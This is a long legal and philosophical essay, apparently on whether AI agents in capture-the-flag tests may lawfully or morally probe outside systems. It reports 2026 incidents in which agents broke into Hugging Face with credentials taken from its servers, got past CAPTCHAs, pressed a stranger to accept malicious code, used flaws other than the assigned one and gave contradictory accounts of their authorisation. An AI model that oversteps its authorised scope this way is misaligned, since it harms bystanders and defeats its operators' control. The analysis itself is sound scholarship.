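Testers can't settle the question by letting agents probe strangers' systems, but they could get closer to an answer by using real servers on the open internet whose owners had privately agreed to take part. The certificates, registration records and company would all be genuine, and the agent would see no sign of the owners' consent.

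## What the law counts as authorisation when a person probes a system

In American and British law, permission to probe a computer has to come from someone with the right to control access to it. Lawyers disagree about whether an owner can refuse permission with a written rule alone or needs a technical barrier such as a password. The answer matters to people who explore beyond the parts of a system they normally use, or who collect data from public web pages. It matters much less to someone who breaks into a stranger's server to win a game, because the stranger never gave permission and has usually put up a barrier.

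Courts developed these rules for human defendants, and how to find intent when software does the probing is a separate question.

### The American test

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1986, is the main US federal law against hacking. It applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and obtains information by doing so. It protects at least all computers that connect to the internet. Offenders face up to ten years in prison, and people who suffer damage or loss can sue them.

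Congress did not define "without authorization", but it defined "exceeds authorized access" as using permitted access to get or change information that a person "is not entitled so to obtain or alter". In 2021 the Supreme Court interpreted this definition, and much of the argument was about the word "so".

The defendant in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) was Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia. He used his own valid login to look up a licence plate in a police database in return for about $5,000. The request was part of an FBI sting. He knew his department allowed searches only for police work, and a jury convicted him of exceeding his authorised access. The trial judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

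The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three. Justice Barrett wrote for the majority that a person exceeds authorised access by entering a part of a computer that is off limits to them, such as a file, folder or database. Van Buren had access to the licence-plate records, so searching them for a bad reason was not a federal hacking crime. The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot enter a system or a particular area of it. Barrett noted that, on the government's reading, an employee who read the news on a work computer against company policy would be a criminal.

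In a footnote, the Court left open whether only technical limits count as a gate or whether limits in contracts and policies do too. The law firm Steptoe argues in *To Understand the CFAA, It Depends on What the Meaning of the Word "So" Is* that carefully worded terms may still count, provided they restrict access to information and not just its use. Orin Kerr, a law professor, had urged the Court to recognise only technical limits.

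*Van Buren* mainly helps people who misuse access they already have. OpenAI's agents did something of this kind in the spring of 2026, when they built a message board using a login meant for installing software. A human contractor who did the same could argue that the gate was up and only the purpose was wrong. The agents had no such access to Hugging Face's production systems, which they entered with credentials taken from the company's own servers. A person who did this could not rely on the footnote, because a system that requires credentials has a gate on either view.

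The question the Court left open matters more inside a contest. Suppose the rules put the scoreboard's administration page off limits, but the organisers forget to set a password. A player who opens the page has broken a written rule without getting past a technical barrier. Whether that is also a federal crime depends on the answer to the Court's open question.

### Withdrawn permission and public pages

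An owner can also withdraw permission. Power Ventures ran a website that let people manage several social networks in one place, and it reached Facebook through the accounts of users who had agreed to this. In December 2008, Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its network address. Power got around the block and continued. In *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), better known as *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Power violated the CFAA by continuing after it received the letter, but not before.

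The judges drew two general rules from earlier cases, according to the law firm Patterson Belknap. First, a person can violate the Act by accessing a computer without permission or after the owner has explicitly revoked permission. Second, breaking a website's terms of use is not enough on its own to violate the Act.

GitHub confirmed that agents in the UK AI Security Institute's tests had violated its terms of service. Under the second rule, a person who did the same would not have committed a federal hacking offence in the Ninth Circuit through that violation alone. The rule would not cover getting into a stranger's isolated environment, as one agent briefly did.

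The first rule limits what an account holder can authorise. Users could let Power into their accounts until Facebook objected, but after that their consent was not enough. An outsider's authorisation to use someone else's account therefore depends on the owner of the service as well as the account holder.

The same court reached a different result for pages that anyone can read. LinkedIn had told hiQ, a data company, to stop collecting information from public LinkedIn profiles. Judge Berzon's opinion in *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2022) upheld a preliminary order in hiQ's favour. The court thought that reading a public page was probably not access without authorisation, even after the owner had objected, because a public website has "erected no gates to lift or lower in the first place" (quoted in the National Law Review's *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*). Facebook, by contrast, had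 put its users' data behind a login.

*hiQ* is limited authority. The court did not finally decide hiQ's rights, because at that stage hiQ only had to raise serious questions about them. Courts in other parts of the country also need not follow the Ninth Circuit. The reasoning covers only reading what a site already shows to everyone, so it doesn't extend to looking for a flaw in the site's server.

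### The British test and the charity website

British law puts more weight on the owner's consent. Under section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence by making a computer perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The attempt does not have to succeed, and the person does not have to be after any particular program or data.

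Under section 17 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person's access is unauthorised if they have no right to control access of that kind and no consent from anyone who does. The consent must be "to access by him of the kind in question", so an owner who lets one employee read a file has not let a stranger read it or given the employee access to everything else.

The defendant in the best-known case on these provisions had a much more sympathetic motive than winning a contest. On New Year's Eve 2004, Daniel Cuthbert, a computer consultant, donated £30 through a website collecting for victims of the Indian Ocean tsunami. Pinsent Masons' *'Regrettable' conviction under Computer Misuse Act* recounts that he received no confirmation or thank-you and feared he had given his details to a phishing site, a fake page set up to steal them. He tested the site's security to find out, and the site turned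 out to be genuine.

Cuthbert's lawyer said he had only been "nudging the door". Judge Purdy convicted Cuthbert in October 2005, fined him £400 and ordered him to pay £600 in costs. The judge did so "with some considerable regret" (Oates, 2005, *Tsunami hacker convicted*), but held that "unauthorised access, however praiseworthy the motives, is an offence" (iTnews, *The Cuthbert conviction*).

The verdict angered many security professionals. The Register's *Security pros savage Tsunami hacker verdict* (2005) reported fears that the prosecution would damage their relationship with the police, who rely on their help to catch real criminals. The decision came from a magistrates' court, so it does not bind other courts. Still, the judge's reading fits section 1, which requires intent to get access and knowledge that the access is unauthorised but has no exception for good motives. A player who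 knowingly probes a stranger's system is unlikely to fare better by arguing that the contest was educational.

The Budapest Convention, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty, requires its members to criminalise intentional access to a computer system "without right". The European Union's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems uses the same phrase and defines it as conduct that the owner or another right holder has not authorised, or that national law does not permit. A legislature can therefore allow some probing without the owner's consent, but a contest organiser cannot.

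### Kerr's argument from social norms

Kerr (2016), in *Norms of Computer Trespass*, makes the best legal argument for giving weight to CTF norms. He starts with ordinary trespass. New York's statute forbids people to enter premises unless they are "licensed or privileged" to do so. That wording hardly explains when entry is allowed, but people know because they share an understanding of how different places work.

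Kerr divides this understanding into three parts. The first is the nature of the place. A visitor needs an invitation to enter a home, but can walk into a flower shop on a weekday afternoon. The second is the means of entry. Customers may enter the shop through its unlocked door, but not through an open window. The third is the context, which includes who holds a key and why. Someone who finds a lost house key in the street has no permission to use it. Permission can also have limits when the owner provides the key. In an Oregon case, an employer gave a worker a house key to feed his pets, and the court held that the worker trespassed when he used it for something else.

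Kerr's approach also explains one of the earliest CFAA cases. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program to demonstrate how weak computer security was. It spread across the internet by exploiting software flaws and guessing passwords. An appeals court upheld his conviction, reasoning that he had no account on the computers his program reached and had used their software in ways unrelated to its intended function.

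If the statute does not define authorisation and social norms fill the gap, a defender of CTF norms could argue that a court should consider the norms of a community that admires unexpected routes into systems. Kerr also thinks that norms for the internet are still unsettled, and that judges should choose the best rules as a matter of policy until those norms settle. A judge would therefore have some freedom to consider the defender's argument.

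But Kerr's trespass norms are "broadly shared attitudes about what conduct amounts to an uninvited entry". They depend on the place and the public that deals with it, not on the visitor's own group. If a climbing club regards shop windows as fair routes, its members may win the club's respect by using them, but a shopkeeper who has never heard of the club has not invited anyone through the window. Similarly, CTF customs do not amount to an invitation from the owner of a system outside the contest.

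Kerr concludes that courts, not juries, have to choose the rule for what counts as authorised. He discusses a survey in which the legal scholar Matthew Kugler asked 593 American adults to rate how authorised the conduct was in real and realistic cases, from one (not at all) to six. Checking the weather on a work computer for personal reasons averaged only 2.32, yet 60% of respondents thought it deserved no punishment and another 32% would have treated it like a parking offence. People evidently call something "unauthorised" when they mean that it breaks a rule, and not that it is a trespass.

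Kerr's preferred rule is authentication, meaning a check that the user is the person with rights to the information. Getting around a password, or exploiting a flaw to avoid one, is unauthorised. Lesser obstacles, such as terms of use, blocked network addresses and unpublished web addresses, are only "speed bumps". He thinks CAPTCHAs are a close case but puts them in the same group, because a website shows the solution to every visitor who can read it. On this view, a person who got past four CAPTCHAs to open accounts, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the UK tests, would not have committed trespass by that act alone. A judge in California ruled more strictly on blocked addresses, and Kerr says the judge was wrong.

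Kerr's rule is fairly generous to people who explore the web, but it still forbids breaking into an outsider's server. One could argue for a more generous rule on the ground that uninvited testing makes everyone safer. That argument concerns security research, so it would apply to anyone who looked for flaws and reported them, whether or not they were playing a game. It would not have helped the agents at Hugging Face, because they reported nothing.

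Contest norms are better evidence of authorisation when the system's owner is taking part in the contest. If a team in an attack-defence contest takes over a whole machine through one service, and the rules don't mention this, custom can show what the organisers probably agreed to. Norms may also show what a player knew. Kerr argues that people commit intentional unauthorised access only if they know the facts that make the access unauthorised, though they need not know the law. If an organiser mistypes an address and a team attacks a stranger's server in good faith, the access is unauthorised but the team is probably not guilty. The British requirement of knowledge supports the same conclusion. The team loses this protection once it learns whose server it is.

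### The arrests at an Iowa courthouse

Even professionals with a written contract can find that the wrong person signed it. In 2019 Iowa's state court administration hired the security firm Coalfire to test its defences, including the physical security of five court buildings. On 11 September, two Coalfire testers, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, entered the Dallas County courthouse. Diaz (2026), the lawyer who later represented them, says in a statement, *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*, that six law enforcement officials told the men they were free to go.

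They were arrested anyway after the county sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived. He thought the courthouse belonged to the county and that the state had no power to authorise a break-in there. Prosecutors charged the testers with burglary and possession of burglary tools, according to Business Record's *Arrested security testers sue Dallas County, sheriff*. KrebsOnSecurity, a security news site, reports that the men spent time in jail, with bail set at $100,000, and that prosecutors dropped the charges in January 2020.

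The testers sued the county and the sheriff, who agreed in January 2026 to pay them $600,000. De Mercurio and Wynn (2026) write in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* that the settlement confirms their work was authorised. It does suggest that the county doubted it would win at trial. But the settlement ended the lawsuit without a ruling on whether a state body could consent to a break-in at a county building.

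The state courts used the courthouse much as a customer uses a rented server. A tenant can usually agree to some tests, such as an attempt to trick its own staff, but may need the landlord's agreement before anyone forces a door. DeMercurio and Wynn at least had written permission from the state courts, which worked in the building. A CTF organiser has no comparable connection to a bystander's server, and neither does an AI developer that tells an agent to find the flag.

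### Protection for good-faith research

Governments have begun to protect some people who probe systems without the owner's permission. In May 2022, the Department of Justice (2022) told US federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must work solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, try to avoid harming anyone, and use what they learn primarily to make that kind of device or service, or its users, safer.

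Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section before bringing any CFAA charge. Legal News (2022) reports that they must inform the Deputy Attorney General if that section advises against the charge. A person who finds flaws in order to extort money from the owners does not qualify as a good-faith researcher by calling it research. Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022) explains that the policy also tells prosecutors not to bring most cases that rest only on a breach of contractual limits. This reduces the practical importance of the question left open in *Van Buren*.

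This policy is a promise about how prosecutors will use their discretion and doesn't change the statute. The digital rights group EFF, in *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022), objected that companies could still sue researchers and that some state laws were even broader than the federal one. The Department of Justice now keeps its announcement in an online archive and warns that the information may be out of date, so a researcher should check the current policy before relying on it.

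Portugal has gone further by changing the law itself. A December 2025 decree, which took effect in April 2026, added an exemption to the country's cybercrime law for researchers whose only aim is to find vulnerabilities and improve security by disclosing them. They must do no more than is necessary, avoid disrupting services or altering data, and promptly report what they find to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre. They may not seek payment beyond their normal professional earnings or use methods such as phishing, stealing passwords or installing malware.

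In December 2025, the UK security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defence for researchers who meet certain safeguards, but his statement does not give anyone a defence in court. The government's online edition of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* lists no outstanding changes to section 1, although Parliament could put a new defence elsewhere in the Act.

A person who hacked an outsider's system to get a CTF flag would struggle to qualify under either the American policy or the Portuguese exemption, because they would be using any flaw they found to solve a puzzle. Reporting the flaw afterwards would help the owner but would not change why they went in. Someone who noticed a weakness by accident, stopped and told the owner would have a much stronger case.

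### Three acts on a stranger's server

Applying the rules to the same situation makes them easier to compare. A CTF player looking for a flag finds a server that belongs to a company outside the contest. The player might scan it, open a page the company has not advertised, or log in with a password someone has left online.

| Act | US federal law | UK law |
|---|---|---|
| Port scan | Probably no offence if it does no damage | Possible offence if the player is looking for a way in |
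| Opening an unlisted page that needs no login | Probably no offence, but not settled nationally | Uncertain; depends on consent and what the player knew |
| Logging in with a password found online | Unauthorised | Unauthorised |

A player who runs a port scan has not bypassed an access control, and the company's machine responds to anyone who sends the same requests. In *Moulton v. VC3* (2000), a federal court in Georgia rejected a CFAA claim over a port scan because the scan had caused no damage, without needing to find that the owner had consented.

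The British offence can begin earlier. A scan makes the company's computer perform a function, so the main issue is what the player intends. It is hard to see an intention to secure access to a program or data if the player only wants to know whether the server is running. But scanning for a weakness to exploit next may already be an offence, provided the player knows that the access they are after is unauthorised.

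An unlisted page is harder to classify. In Andrew Auernheimer's case, two men used a program to guess web addresses on an AT&T site and collected more than 100,000 customers' email addresses. A jury convicted Auernheimer under the CFAA, but an appeals court reversed the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district, and it did not decide whether the access was authorised. Kerr, who represented Auernheimer, argues that it was, because AT&T had published the pages without requiring a login, and the later reasoning in *hiQ* supports him.

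Some web addresses, however, work as passwords. A site may put a long secret code in a link so that only the recipient can open a private file. Kerr makes a similar point about login cookies, the codes that browsers store to keep people signed in. He accepts that using someone else's cookie is a trespass, even though technically it may look much like guessing an address, and admits that the difference is a matter of social understanding. A player who finds such a link should therefore ask what the code is for, not just whether the page opens.

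In the UK, the player would have to argue that the company consented to visits by putting the page online, or at least that the player did not know otherwise. This is plausible for an ordinary page that the company forgot to link to, but less so for an obviously internal one, and Cuthbert's conviction is a reason for caution. Contest norms can be stricter than the law. Coldwind considers it abuse to guess the addresses of unreleased puzzles, but doing so would not be trespass under Kerr's rule.

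The password is the easiest of the three cases to judge. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* treats logging in with a stolen password as the standard example of access without authorisation. A password that its owner exposed by accident is more like Kerr's lost key, but the finder has no more right to use it than a thief. The player would also be unauthorised under section 17 in the UK, because nobody entitled to control the account had consented.

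If the account holder had deliberately shared the password, Kerr would ask on whose behalf the player was acting. An assistant who collects a professor's email at the professor's request is authorised, but someone who uses a shared login for their own ends is not, and a player after a flag would normally be doing the latter. If the company itself had published the password for visitors, as some do with demonstration accounts, the player would be authorised, but only to enter the areas the account was meant to open.

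## Who is legally answerable when an AI agent exceeds its authorisation

Prosecutors can charge only people and organisations, so when an AI agent breaks into a system, a court must consider what the humans behind it intended, knew or risked. The main hacking offences require that someone meant to get into the system. A developer that tried to keep its agent in a sandbox may therefore not be guilty of them, even if a person who did what the agent did would be. The system's owner may still be able to sue for negligence or breach of contract, because those claims do not require intent to break in.

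### An intrusion that nobody intended

The CFAA requires intentional access, and the main British offence requires both intent and knowledge. Just Security, a law and policy site, explains that most ordinary American criminal statutes likewise require defendants to have known the facts that made their conduct criminal.

The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) says that a human who knowingly used an unknown flaw to enter another organisation's systems would undoubtedly commit a crime, but that the matter is more complex when an autonomous agent does it. In the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, the agents' actions would probably have broken the CFAA if a person had carried them out, but no individual operator had directed them, according to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*.

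Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) asks why the US isn't charging OpenAI, and how the case differs from the Morris worm, the 1988 program that spread across the internet. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, three lawyers at Ballard Spahr, also rely on the Morris case in *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), because the court upheld Morris's conviction although his program spread without further direction from him. They also cite a 2021 case against Porsche, in which a court accepted that the claimant had adequately alleged intent after a remote software update caused damage the company had not wanted.

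Both cases differ from OpenAI's because the access was intended, even though the damage wasn't. Morris wrote his program to get into other people's computers, and Porsche meant its update to reach its customers' cars. OpenAI, by its own account, wanted its agents to stay in the sandbox. The precedents make it hard for a developer to argue that it is innocent merely because the software acted alone, but they don't establish that OpenAI intended to enter Hugging Face's systems.

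A prosecutor could reply that OpenAI told the agents to attack something and switched off their filters. But it told them to attack machines that it controlled, which does not show that it wanted them to break into another company's. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that sources told Reuters OpenAI did not notice the days-long hack. If staff had watched the agents enter Hugging Face and let them continue, intent would be much easier to prove.

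### How far recklessness helps

Cohen and colleagues think another part of the CFAA could apply. It covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result. They argue it could be reckless to set a highly capable model to exploit software flaws with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside world.

A jury might well agree that this was reckless, but in this provision recklessness concerns only the damage. The prosecutor would still need to prove that the access was intentional and that it caused damage. The CFAA defines damage as impairment to the integrity or availability of data or systems, so copying private files may not be enough.

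British law has a similar gap. The Computer Misuse Act has an offence for people who are reckless about impairing a computer, but it applies only if they know that what they are doing is unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya asks whether it should be a crime to recklessly or negligently release a system that can cause real cyber harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists criminal negligence as a possible basis for charging the developer when a user tells an agent to commit a crime. For an unauthorised intrusion, a legislature would probably have to create a negligence offence first.

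The CFAA also lets victims sue for damage or loss, and Cohen and colleagues think this might allow claims based on recklessness or foreseeability. But the loss must result from a violation of the Act, so intent still matters. The Act also excludes claims for negligent software design. A company whose systems an agent has entered may do better to sue for ordinary negligence.

### Negligence, agency and contract

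In a negligence claim, the system's owner would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and caused foreseeable harm. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* notes that each new incident makes it easier to argue that the next one was foreseeable.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI had warning even before July. A blog post, *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, points to results in the ExploitGym paper of May 2026. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but the researchers counted only 120 because the model had captured the other 90 through a flaw other than the assigned one. This shows that agents ignored limits on method, although finding a second flaw in a target is very different from attacking another company.

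OpenAI's experience with its agents in May and June is better evidence. After the agents took over a software service, OpenAI repaired it before restarting the tests, so a court would have to decide whether a careful developer would have done more. The claimant would also have to show a kind of loss that the law compensates. American and English courts often refuse negligence damages for purely financial loss, and much of the cost of a break-in is the time staff spend investigating it.

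Under agency law, a developer's precautions might not matter. An employer is generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, sometimes even when they use a method the employer has forbidden. If courts treated AI agents in the same way, OpenAI's instruction to use only one flaw would not necessarily protect it, because the agents were still trying to finish the task OpenAI had set. But in law an "agent" is a person who has agreed to act for someone else, and an AI agent does not meet that definition. A court could extend the rule by analogy, but that would be a considerable step, since it would make developers liable for some intrusions they had taken every reasonable care to prevent.

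Contract law is most useful to platforms whose users have agreed to terms. An outsider like Hugging Face could rely on it only if the developer had accepted terms that covered the conduct. When an agent opens an account, as GPT-5.6 Sol did during the UK tests, a court would have to decide whether the agent's click to accept the terms bound the organisation running it. A developer and the firm that supplied a faulty test environment can also agree by contract which of them bears the cost, but that agreement can't take away an injured outsider's right to sue either of them.

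### Evaluators, deploying companies and users

An evaluator may know more about a particular test than the developer. AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet, so it could not claim, as Anthropic could, that it had thought they were offline. That would help someone suing AISI for negligence, but it would not prove that AISI intended its agents to press a stranger to accept malicious code. Pinsent Masons reports that when AISI detected the activity, it ended the tests, isolated the affected environments and, later the same day, disabled access to the models. An evaluator that let the agents carry on after learning what they were doing would find it much harder to deny intent.

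A company that deploys an agent usually decides which accounts and networks the agent can use. Suppose a retailer gives an agent a login to a supplier's ordering system, and the supplier then tells the retailer to stop. The retailer knows about the refusal, even if the agent's developer has never heard of the supplier. If the retailer keeps the agent running there, it would be in a weaker legal position than a company whose agent had found its own way into a system nobody had mentioned.

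Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document each decision to reduce an agent's safeguards before they make it, including the risks, the containment measures and who approved the decision. They think such a record can be an effective defence against a claim of recklessness. It could also hurt the company if it shows that someone identified the danger and went ahead without dealing with it.

The user is easiest to hold responsible when they asked for the break-in. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* starts from that case, where the user supplies the criminal intent and the agent carries out the act. But in Australia, an agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system when its user had asked only for a place in a class. A user in that position has no obvious criminal intent, unless they see what the agent is doing and tell it to continue.

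### Whether an agent's reasoning counts as knowledge

Before the agents entered Hugging Face, one of them wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. If an OpenAI employee had written that and then broken in, the note would be strong evidence against the employee. It would probably count against OpenAI too, because the law commonly treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work.

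The same rule should arguably apply to an agent's chain of thought. Otherwise, a company could become less answerable for the same intrusion by replacing its security staff with software. The company chose to delegate the work, benefits from it and can store every word the agent writes, while most employers have no such record of their employees' thoughts.

But the rule for employees assumes that an employee can tell the employer what they have learned and usually has a duty to do so. The agents at Hugging Face told nobody at OpenAI. An agent can also contradict itself, as Claude Opus 4.7 did when Anthropic questioned it about its authorisation. A court would then have to decide which answer to treat as the company's knowledge.

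It would be safer to treat the agent's reasoning as a record that can give people knowledge only once they read it. An employee who reads during a test that the agent has left its scope then knows it. A company that ignores an alarm may be negligent or reckless, and criminal courts sometimes treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it. OpenAI's staff received an alarm in June and let the test continue, so what they saw then matters more than reasoning that nobody read until after the attack. That reasoning still helps investigators establish what happened.

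Companies might respond to such a rule by reading less. Courts could discourage this by asking what a careful company would have monitored, especially when the company before them had switched off other safeguards.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

A user's permission does not clearly entitle an AI agent to access a platform that has barred it. The leading case, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, has so far gone mostly in the AI company's favour but has not settled that point.

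Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop through a user's logged-in Amazon account. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and keep to the public parts of its site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Amazon says it demanded that Perplexity stop and tried to block the assistant. It sued Perplexity in November 2025. In *AI Agents and the CFAA*, Kerr (2026) describes the basic issue as whether an AI company commits a federal hacking crime when the user wants its agent on Amazon and Amazon does not.

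In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found that Perplexity was probably liable for its AI agent's access to Amazon, because Amazon had not authorised that access, whatever Perplexity's customers had agreed to. She granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues. Her decision was consistent with *Power Ventures*, in which the Ninth Circuit had let Facebook withdraw permission from a company acting for Facebook's own users. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the appeals court paused the injunction before it took effect.

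On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. It reasoned that the CFAA applies to a person who accesses a computer, and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The person using that tool was the Amazon customer. The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour, because Amazon's theory might have made ordinary users criminals.

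Much of the ruling depended on how Comet works. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that, on the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. The judges said the result might differ for an agent that had more autonomy or interacted more directly with a website's servers.

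As Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* notes, the court therefore decided who had probably accessed the platform, not whether that access was authorised. It did not overrule *Power Ventures* or hold that a customer can override a platform's refusal.

Opinions on the ruling differ mainly over who controls the agent. EFF, which supported Perplexity in the appeal, thinks the court was right because users operate the tool. A software industry association argued that the judges had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control and had created "profound uncertainty" about when an operator answers for its agent, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, expects courts to look more closely at how AI companies help their users, with no clear line at which the company becomes responsible.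 He also points out that if the user is the one accessing the site, the platform might sue the user. He would not want people to have to check whether they may visit each website, but he sees why the law might support a platform that has clearly refused access.

The Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and told customers that an unauthorised agent breached the conditions they had accepted.

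*Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that, at a hearing in November, the trial judge indicated that a claim about the actions of Perplexity's own employees might be viable. Such a claim would avoid the difficulty that software is not a person. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that by 1 December the judge had cut some of Amazon's claims but allowed those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. The ruling lets Amazon try to prove those claims but does not establish that Perplexity broke the law.

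| Issue | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Whether Perplexity itself accessed Amazon's computers through a user's browser | Probably not, on the evidence the Ninth Circuit had in August |
| Whether a user can authorise an agent that the platform has refused | No ruling from the Ninth Circuit |
| Whether the assistant on iPhones and iPads broke the law | Claims proceeding, with no finding yet |
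| Whether Amazon can restrict its customers' use of agents by contract | The August ruling leaves Amazon free to do so |
| Whether Perplexity is liable in contract or tort for its assistant's acts | Left open by the Ninth Circuit in August |

The ruling may be less helpful to the developers involved in the 2026 intrusions than it appears. OpenAI was testing its own agents, so no customer was using them. If an agent is a tool, OpenAI was most naturally the person using it. A court that followed this reasoning could find that OpenAI had accessed Hugging Face's systems, but it would still have to decide whether OpenAI had done so intentionally.

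### Investigations and enforcement

Official inquiries can establish facts without establishing liability. A US Senate probe, an Australian parliamentary inquiry and a Federal Trade Commission investigation are at most steps towards deciding who should answer for an agent's conduct. Legislators can take evidence and propose laws, but they can't convict a company or order it to compensate a victim. The Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can bring a case, but it would then have to prove the case or settle. Similarly, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed what their agents had done, they admitted facts that a claimant could use, but they didn't admit to breaking the law.

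Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, before the July intrusion, directs the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally. Cohen and colleagues warn that companies testing agents with reduced safeguards may now face legal exposure that did not exist a few months earlier. Prosecutors may look harder for such cases, but an executive order cannot remove the statute's requirement of intent. When Cohen and colleagues wrote in August, no court had decided how to assess intent when an AI system causes an intrusion.

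## Whether the norms of a game can justify acts against people outside it

The norms of a game can permit players to treat one another in ways that would otherwise be wrong, because the players have agreed to it. They cannot permit the same treatment of people who have not agreed, so the CTF custom of reaching the flag by any route does not permit an agent to probe a bystander's server. A few other defences of uninvited probing are stronger, but almost none of them depend on the norms of a CTF.

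Whether a game's norms can justify acts against people outside it is a moral question, and a court's answer does not settle it. Because the question is whether the act was permissible, it matters as much for an operator who deploys an agent as for the agent.

### The argument in numbered steps

The defence from CTF norms goes like this:

1. CTF norms permit any route to the flag.
2. The agent was playing a CTF.
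3. The agent's route to the flag ran through this third party's system.
4. So CTF norms permitted the agent to probe this third party's system.
5. Whatever the norms of a game permit a player to do, the player may do.
6. So the agent may probe this third party's system.

Premise 2 is true of most of the 2026 incidents. Premise 3 is true of some, although the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need its systems to get their flags.

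Premise 1 is false of the well-known contests, whose organisers confine players to designated targets. But an organiser could list every machine on the internet as a target. Premise 1 would then be true, and the defence would depend on premise 5.

Premise 5 is ambiguous because "may" has two meanings. If it means that the game doesn't penalise the act, premise 5 is trivially true, but the conclusion is only that the organisers won't disqualify the agent. The defence works only if "may" means that the act is morally permissible, and in that sense premise 5 is false. For example, if a scavenger hunt awards points for a garden gnome and lets teams get one from anywhere, a team that takes one from a stranger's lawn has still stolen it.

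Premise 5 becomes plausible with a condition: a player may do what the norms permit if everyone whose rights are at stake has accepted those norms. Anyone defending the argument then has to show that the third party accepted the norms.

### How consent changes an act

Punching someone in the face is ordinarily a serious wrong, but boxers do it to one another for a living. A reader asked how agreeing on the rules of football could remove normal moral constraints. Burnham (2006) answers that the usual explanation is consent, since players who join a game agree to undergo acts that would otherwise be wrong.

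On Dempsey's account, valid consent creates an "exclusionary permission", which roughly means that the other person may set aside reasons that would normally count against the act. An act done on that permission is no longer a wrong "against the consenting person". The permission is limited to that person's rights, so a boxer can waive their own right not to be punched but not anyone else's. *The Scope of Consent* likewise treats the changes that consent makes as limited, and starts from rights that the consenting person already has.

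Consent is also limited in what it covers. A boxer agrees to punches from one opponent, with gloves on, until the bell, but not to a bite or a punch from the opponent's trainer. Consent must also meet certain conditions to count at all. In *Forms and conditions*, Simmons (1998) includes the conditions that nobody has forced or exploited the person and that the content of the agreement is acceptable. So even willing players can't make everything permissible between themselves.

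Kershnar (2019) holds that an act is permissible if it infringes nobody's rights and breaks no other moral constraint that applies even when breaking it would do more good. He argues that the violence in mixed martial arts passes this test. Deliberately punching someone in the front row would fail it, because a person who buys a ringside seat may accept some risk that a fighter will fall on them but hasn't agreed to fight. The owner of a third-party server hasn't accepted even that kind of risk, because they have no part in the capture-the-flag game.

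### Rawls on practices and moves

A defender might reply that consent is the wrong test, because players don't have to justify each move separately. The classic explanation for this is in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), where the American political philosopher Rawls distinguishes justifying a practice from justifying an act within it. A practice, in his sense, is an activity whose rules define its roles, moves and penalties, such as a game or a trial.

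John Rawls imagines a boy asking his father why a man went to jail yesterday. The father can answer that the man robbed a bank and that a court found him guilty. If the boy asks why people put one another in jail at all, the father has to explain what good it does. Someone inside a practice usually only has to give the first kind of answer. In baseball, a batter gets three strikes, and one who asks for a fourth because it would be best on the whole this once has misunderstood the game.

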